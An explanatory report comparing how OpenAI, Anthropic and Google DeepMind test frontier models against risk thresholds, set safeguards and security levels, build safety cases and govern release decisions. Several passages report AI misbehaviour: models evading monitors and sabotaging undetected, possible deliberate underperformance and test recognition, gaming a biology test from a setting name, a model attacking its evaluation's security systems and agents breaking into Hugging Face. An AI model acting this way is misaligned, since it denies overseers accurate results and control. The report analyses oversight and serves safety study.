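Anthropic had disclosed the missing elicitation techniques in an internal report and considered it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models. It concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. The missing elicitation was probably the most serious lapse, because a weak test may miss a dangerous ability that a stronger test could still detect three days late.

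OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are a good example of strong elicitation. According to OpenAI, experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used web browser and standard research tools. Astra could work with up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, so it would have failed a one-day test. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version. It succeeded in another 12 hours.

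OpenAI still describes its tests as a lower bound on what Astra can do, since more training, longer runs or better tools might bring out more. Other distortions can overstate its abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI thinks prior exposure may have inflated that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. In a biology test where one in every five candidates was correct, some interim versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test environment that there was only one correct candidate.

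OpenAI compares Astra's results with an "indicative threshold" for each test, usually the score of a strong human expert. The table gives the four tests OpenAI used to judge whether Astra had reached High for biological weapons. Because refusals distort scores, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in the last column.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
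|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge for making biological threats | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the tests before the adjustment and three after it. The practical knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting all 16 refusals as correct gives an upper bound, because Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions instead. On this test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, still above the threshold.

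As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies with real users might change that conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, because recent models do so well on them that the results are no longer very informative.

### Showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and ruling it out

Most of these tests are useful mainly as evidence that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. They can't show that it has, because they test easier tasks than the one the threshold describes. For example, answering questions about failed experiments is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon from start to finish, so a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help make the weapon.

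An invented example shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. It runs a screening test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, and that 30% of models without it would pass too. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 3%:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.03

If the model passes, the chance rises only to about 43%:

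(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The company could reasonably rule the ability out if the model failed the test. A pass would not establish whether the model has the ability. To find out, the company would need stronger evidence, such as a trial with volunteers or a demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which can take months.

Ruling out a dangerous ability also depends heavily on how well testers elicit it. If they did this so poorly that only half of the models with the ability would show it in testing, a model that didn't show it would still have a 15% chance of having it, not far below the company's initial estimate of 20%.

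OpenAI used this kind of reasoning to conclude that Astra had not reached Critical for biological weapons. In one test, the model was shown how about half of a set of small changes to a well-studied human protein affected its function, and had to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI argues that a poor result on this test may indicate limited ability to design a new pathogen, which is a far more open-ended problem. Astra scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60. It also scored below the thresholds on the other three tests, which included predicting which coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI calls the indicative thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts.

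This reasoning fails if a model deliberately underperforms on tests. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without the monitors noticing. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can underperform undetected, not that it tends to. But the risk does not seem to be shrinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra's successor showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and worries that its slightly lower scores on some biology tests could reflect deliberate underperformance.

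### Claude Opus 4: acting before the evidence is complete

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name at the time for a set of safeguards matched to a model's abilities. The company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with CBRN weapons. But according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for every earlier model, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day with the ordinary safeguards.

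The argument for this approach is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unnecessary filter would inconvenience some biologists, but if Opus 4 was above the threshold and Anthropic had waited for proof, the model would have been available without the filter to people who wanted to make weapons.

Preparation also made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Seven months earlier, it had described its plans for these safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers as users interact with the model. A company with no safeguards ready faces a harder choice when it can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, because being cautious means delaying the model.

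One disadvantage is that outsiders learn less about the model, because "we cannot rule it out" could describe a model that is almost certainly dangerous or one that is probably harmless but hard to test.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a judgement that tests could not settle

Nine months later, Anthropic handled uncertainty about models' AI research abilities differently. Its threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

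On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that it did not want to rely only on its own subjective assessments. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

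Anthropic therefore recorded a negative finding but still did work closely related to what a positive one would have required, which may have made the exact finding less important in practice. But it treated uncertainty less cautiously than it had with Opus 4, when doubt was enough for it to apply the stronger safeguards that the threshold called for. The outcome for Opus 4.6 rested on the company's confidence in a judgement that it openly described as subjective.

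### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and advice from experts. Before reaching a final answer, OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, it said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

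The case for the Critical rating rested on evidence other than the perfect ExploitBench score. To avoid the problem of prior exposure, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. The browser attack described above was stronger evidence still, because it demonstrated the dangerous task itself. In a separate trial, Astra found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and, within 12 hours, used one of them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

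Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

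One route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's most detailed demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge whether success there would carry over to others. OpenAI chose the Critical rating, even though it could have used Irregular's results to argue for staying at High and the stricter rating brought heavier requirements for its own product.

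### AI research in November 2026

Anthropic's finding of November 10, 2026, that it had met its automated R&D threshold is different because the company relied on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It said this in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. A finding based on expectations gives earlier warning, which is valuable for this threshold because proof would come only after AI progress had already sped up dramatically. But outsiders can't check a forecast by repeating a test, and a company could delay such a finding by forecasting slower progress.

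Some observed evidence already suggested the same thing. Five days before the filing, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

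This appears to be the doubling the threshold requires, with the required cause, but it may not be enough. The threshold concerns AI capabilities in general, and models may be improving faster on well-specified tasks than on open-ended ones. METR's comparison period may also differ from the baseline Anthropic set in version 3.4. Readers can't easily check either point because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

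A week after Anthropic, OpenAI also found that a model had reached a threshold, though a lower one. In September, OpenAI had rated Astra below High for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from the company's own research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them, which fell short of the indicative threshold. On November 17, OpenAI released two new models and rated the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High. The other, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the result instead of dodging it.

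OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents are still uneven research assistants. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the release, estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

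According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind had reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

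These reports can all be accurate, because the companies are at different stages and ask different questions. OpenAI's High rating concerns how much a model helps researchers, while METR and Google DeepMind were measuring the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That seems inconsistent with the October report unless the effect grew quickly or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. Google DeepMind would need updated measurements of its progress to tell which explanation is right, and whether it has reached its first critical level for AI research.

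## What counts as adequate safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer must decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release and, in some cases, for further training. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. None of the three gives a figure for the risk it would accept, so the standards differ mainly in what each company must consider and what evidence it must produce.

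### OpenAI: risk "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result the safeguard must reach. They put this in the Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk and any notable limits of the evidence. This process replaced the 2023 method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach OpenAI now calls "flawed".

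OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately. For malicious users, it can argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions would prevent the harm, that oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access and tools. OpenAI must make at least one of these arguments for every plausible route to harm it knows of.

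A model that people can trick into giving dangerous answers could therefore still meet the standard if OpenAI showed that it catches those people quickly enough. Relying on detection makes sense for a cyberattack that takes many steps over several days, but is less convincing for a biology question, where one good answer may be all an attacker needs.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements after a competitor releases a poorly protected model, but it must rigorously confirm the facts, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that comparison. Even so, its requirements could fall to just above those of the least careful competitor.

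### Google DeepMind: acceptable residual risk

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that has reached none of the company's capability levels, because such a model should not be able to contribute much to serious harm. If a model has reached any of these levels, the risk that remains after safeguards must be acceptable and the model's weights must be adequately secured.

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the condition on residual risk applies only to external release, because the company thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. For AI research and misalignment, it also applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure, because a misaligned model could do damage there without help from an outside user. The condition does not apply to further development for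 any of these risks.

To judge the risk of misuse, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. For misalignment risk, it considers the model's tendencies and past incidents. It can approve a model that has reached the stealth and situational awareness level if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous.

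The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Outsiders can see from its criteria which evidence matters, but the criteria don't define "acceptable", so two careful assessors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Anthropic: from lists of controls to a "strong argument"

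Until February 2026, Anthropic used AI Safety Levels to set its safeguards, with ASL-2 for ordinary models and ASL-3 for models that reached its threshold for known weapons. Its original 2023 policy specified many of the controls in detail, but in October 2024 the company began instead to describe the results the controls had to achieve.

Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to show that ASL-3 safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Tests with hired attackers had to show that people with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic also had to state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, and to show that it would find and fix weaknesses quickly.

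Another requirement was "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model's refusals, a filter and a monitoring system each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if any disguise that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the layers together still miss one in ten. A company therefore has to test them together as well as separately.

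Anthropic expected more dangerous models to need ASL-4, but never published a full set of requirements for it. In version 3.0 it stopped trying to define future levels by listing requirements. It now says a list of controls is too rigid for models that don't exist yet, and that it is better to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It still uses ASL-3 as a name for its existing protections.

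The change also separated what Anthropic promises from what it thinks the industry should do. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic had previously presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments. The table compares the commitments and recommendations in version 3.4.

| Threshold | What a developer should strongly argue | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors |
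|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Novel weapons | The same is true of well-funded, well-staffed groups | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response |
| Misalignment | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly and substantially likelier | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
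| Automated R&D | Neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders will gain significant help, and the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophe | Research much stronger security, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, improve its search for weaknesses and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |

For known weapons and misalignment, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations continuously but does not guarantee it. The gap between what it recommends and what it expects to do is widest for automated R&D, a threshold it found in November 2026 that it had reached. The argument it recommends for this threshold must cover misuse by the company's own chief executive. It must also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

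Outsiders can check a list of controls more easily than an argument. They can verify whether a company has installed a particular filter, but they may disagree about whether an argument is strong. But a company could install everything on a list and still miss a new kind of attack, which an argument would have to address. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

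### Security levels

Most of these safeguards work only while the model's weights are secure. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for weight security. Each level describes the attackers that a company's defences should usually stop. Google DeepMind uses the goals of the RAND levels but does not commit to the specific measures RAND lists. It also adds an intermediate level called 2+.

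| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop | Where the frameworks call for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Baseline for Google DeepMind's 2+ |
| 2+ | These hackers, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | Google DeepMind: critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
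| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Google DeepMind: AI that substantially accelerates AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google DeepMind: full automation of an AI research team. Anthropic's industry recommendation: novel weapons and automated R&D |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

At Level 2+, for example, a company might vet employees with sensitive access, check training data for tampering and have staff ready to respond to attacks at any hour. Level 3 adds measures to prevent any one person from gaining access alone. Level 4 adds stronger isolation of the weights and better protection of data centres.

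Google DeepMind considers Level 2+ enough for its weapons threshold because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It recommends Level 4 for full automation because someone with enough computing power could use the stolen model to quickly develop far more dangerous ones.

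Anthropic's ASL-3 security covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes states that specifically target the company, so it falls short of Level 4. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. It argued that the weapons threat depends on many people using an unprotected model, and that this is more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from a theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also loosened the standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under it.

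Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that Level 4 must be an industry-wide effort. An invented example shows why. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to

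1 − 0.98 × 0.8² ≈ 0.37

If all three do so, it falls to

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

The argument is much weaker when one company has a clear lead, because thieves cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. Google DeepMind may nevertheless accept security below the recommended level, for instance if it matches what other companies give similar models. Anthropic does not commit to reaching Level 4 unilaterally, but it promises to fund ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers.

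OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security practices for models rated High instead of using the RAND scale. These include practices such as limiting access to those who need it, requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and hiring independent auditors. The list is easier to check than a general goal, but it leaves out which attackers the company expects to stop. A High rating for self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra received in November 2026, triggers only these security controls.

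### How a safety case works

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might begin a safety case. The developer specifies the outcomes it must rule out, then justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system. For instance, it might have to show that the weights are secure or that customers who retrain the model will follow the terms of service. It can then divide a large system into parts that are easier to analyse.

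Heron, the invented model whose filter failed when testers rephrased their questions, could have a short safety case after the repair:

- Claim: releasing Heron will not make a small group significantly more likely to produce a known pathogen.
- Argument: the group could get useful help only by bypassing the filter or stealing the weights, and it is very unlikely to manage either.
- Evidence: twenty specialists spent a month trying to bypass the repaired filter and found no reliable method. A separate team tried to steal the weights and failed.

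A reviewer might object that real attackers would try for longer than a month, which the company could address with more testing. A more serious objection is that the group could divide its project into questions that each look harmless, because the argument doesn't cover this route to harm. The specialists could spend another month attacking the filter in the same way without finding it.

OpenAI now wants to use this approach during training as well as before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of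 capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarizes the guidelines for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover three subjects:

- Alignment: staff check the training data and fix tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour.
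- Containment: the company isolates the model from other systems, keeps testing that isolation and preserves records of what the model does in a form nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: the company tries to catch every known type of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

Someone outside the training team must also write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the team must respond to it. This report is especially useful because people who have spent months preparing a training run may overlook reasons to stop it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

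*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for departing from established safety engineering practice. One difference is timing. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers normally begin a safety case while designing a system and maintain it throughout the system's life. Google DeepMind requires one only after a model has reached a critical level. OpenAI's guidelines are closer to established practice because they apply before training continues and a new problem can reopen the case.

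OpenAI's point about complexity fairly explains why an AI safety case may be less rigorous than one for an aircraft, but it does not reduce the risk. A document called a safety case may also inspire more confidence than its evidence justifies. This would matter even more if regulators relied on these documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

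### The safeguards OpenAI accepted for Astra

The release of Astra in September 2026 was the first test of OpenAI's standard for a model rated Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI instead described the necessary safeguards in its September 1 announcement, where it also said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. It released the model two days later.

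OpenAI set two main requirements for Astra. Safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The model also had to be very well aligned, with a second layer of protection that could quickly detect and contain harmful actions it took on its own. The second requirement applied both during development and after release.

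OpenAI guarded against misuse by training Astra to refuse harmful requests and by using automated screening and investigation of suspicious activity. It made the model more cautious with higher-risk accounts and extended monitoring of high-risk users across conversations. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later.

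In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, so OpenAI's case depends heavily on the other layers. The comparison with Sol is also a poor measure of total risk, because Astra can do more damage when its safeguards fail. If failures became five times rarer but each did ten times as much damage, the expected harm would double. OpenAI's framework calls for a minimum result for each safeguard, but OpenAI gave none for this test in its announcement.

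To protect against misalignment during development, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly, encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored everything the model did, including its chain of thought. A version also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company extended this monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. When the monitor flags an action, it can stop the task or prompt the user for a review, which sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

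OpenAI based one alignment test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

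These results are good evidence of improvement, but zero failures in a test does not mean zero risk. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without a failure:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In a larger simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Some of Astra's actions still raised concern.

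Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that the model had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI saw no sign of coded messages in its reasoning, and thought the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

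So OpenAI accepted weaker evidence from monitoring partly because it had stronger evidence of alignment. But both kinds of evidence can fail at once. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. A model that behaved well because it recognized a test, and didn't mention this in its visible reasoning, would look safe in both testing and monitoring. OpenAI says it needs ways to check alignment that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

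## Who assesses, advises and decides inside the company

Reasonable people could have reached a different decision about Astra from the same evidence, so it matters who makes these decisions and whom they answer to.

An invented case makes the companies easier to compare. Three days before the launch of Heron, the model from the earlier examples, testers confirm that a user can get past its filter by splitting up a weapons project. They want a month to repair the filter, but the sales team has already promised Heron to customers.

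### OpenAI: an advisory group and a chief executive

At OpenAI, technical staff run automated tests on every model the Preparedness Framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside specialists.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews the Safeguards Report. For Heron, it could recommend release, ask for more tests of the filter, or find the filter inadequate and propose other terms, such as release only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to reduce the risk with as little disruption as possible, so the group would probably prefer a limited release to a month's delay for everyone.

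The SAG approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and chooses when to examine a model that may be near Critical. But it only advises on release. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. OpenAI sets no conditions on who the designee may be, so it could be an executive responsible for meeting sales targets.

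Leadership also decides what resources to commit to carrying out the framework, and these can be substantial. OpenAI's monitoring for Astra added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. An adviser can recommend such a system, but somebody has to divert the computing power from other work.

The SAG's members depend on the leaders they advise, who appoint them and their chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. Short terms bring in fresh views, but a member who often recommends delay may worry about being replaced. Longer terms would give members more protection.

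Leadership can even decide without the SAG, because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule makes sense because the group could otherwise block a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review, without having to make a case against the launch. But a deadline for the SAG's advice would solve the same problem. As written, the rule could let the chief executive release Heron before the SAG had looked at the new flaw.

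Three days might be enough if the chief executive wanted the advice. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent cases, such as when staff suddenly learn something new about a model's safety, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can work with leadership on an immediate response.

If OpenAI's leadership rejects the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the board can reverse that decision, but outsiders might never learn that the advice was rejected. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information. The company promises to explain publicly why it released a model, but not to disclose what the SAG recommended.

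OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, does not change who makes deployment decisions. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. For details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework. The commitment therefore limits the chief executive only to the extent that the chief executive does not decide what counts as acceptable.

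OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a single executive who is confident in Heron to release it, whereas a single worried executive could stop the release if OpenAI extended the veto in its training guidelines to cover releases.

### Anthropic: joint approval

Anthropic's most detailed decision procedure is for its Risk Reports. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The drafters may use these comments to improve the report.

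The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They also receive the internal feedback, so they can see any criticisms the drafters leave out of the report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do next with its models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate governance body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

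Joint approval suggests that either person can refuse. This would give the RSO more power than OpenAI's SAG, which can only recommend. But Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and removes the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, the RSO may find it much harder to refuse in practice than the joint approval rule implies.

Heron's launch might also fall between two Risk Reports. Anthropic would then have to publish a separate analysis if Heron were significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed. The policy sets out a procedure of drafting, feedback and joint approval for Risk Reports but not for these separate analyses, so the testers would have to rely mainly on the RSO, who approves relevant release decisions.

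Customers might have been using Heron for months by the time the next Risk Report appeared. The chief executive and the RSO could still restrict or withdraw Heron, but this is harder than postponing a launch because customers may already depend on it.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the RSO six duties:

- propose changes to the policy when needed
- approve relevant development and release decisions, based on the company's risk assessments
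- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

If one person does all of this, staff know whom to ask and can get quick, consistent answers from someone who understands the whole policy. It is also clear who was responsible if something goes wrong.

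These duties can conflict. Suppose the RSO decides that Heron is not "significantly more capable" than earlier models, so Anthropic does not have to publish a separate analysis, and then approves the launch. An engineer disagrees and files a complaint. If the complaint goes to the RSO, the RSO has to judge whether their own decision broke a rule that they also interpreted. Even an honest officer could find it hard to be impartial, because upholding the complaint would mean admitting a mistake and perhaps restricting a product.

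Anthropic staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names. They can send the complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but Anthropic must also offer as a recipient at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

This protection is useful but leaves two gaps. The alternative executive could be the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the RSO and may have wanted the launch. The investigator would also have to decide what "significantly more capable" means, and the policy assigns such judgements to the RSO. Anthropic could close the second gap by having someone else interpret the policy when a complaint challenges the RSO's interpretation.

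### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Under Google DeepMind's framework, testers run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to one of the company's capability levels. Once staff have written the residual risk assessment and any safety case, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable. External releases and high-risk internal uses can go ahead only after this decision.

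Google DeepMind does not identify this function in version 3.1, so it could be a committee, a single executive or different people for different launches. The change log mentions a new description of the company's internal governance, which is one short paragraph. Google DeepMind states there that it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, but it does not publish the definitions. It also states that its process includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for referring problems upwards.

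A company of Google's size may have sensible reasons not to name committees, since it may rename them or send different products to different ones. But a framework could still bar anyone responsible for a model's launch from approving that model's risk assessment. Without such a rule, an outsider cannot tell whether Heron's testers would make their case to an independent reviewer or to the executive who had promised the model to customers.

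The unnamed function also has some power over how much testing happens. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment before a small release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the function finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached one of the capability levels. This method is reasonable because it doesn't rely on the model being below those levels, but it makes the release depend almost entirely on the function's judgement about who will have access.

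The table compares the paths to a decision in the three current frameworks.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Technical staff | The company's specialists | Staff, not identified further |
| Advises | SAG, sometimes with outside experts | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outsiders | Internal and external experts as needed |
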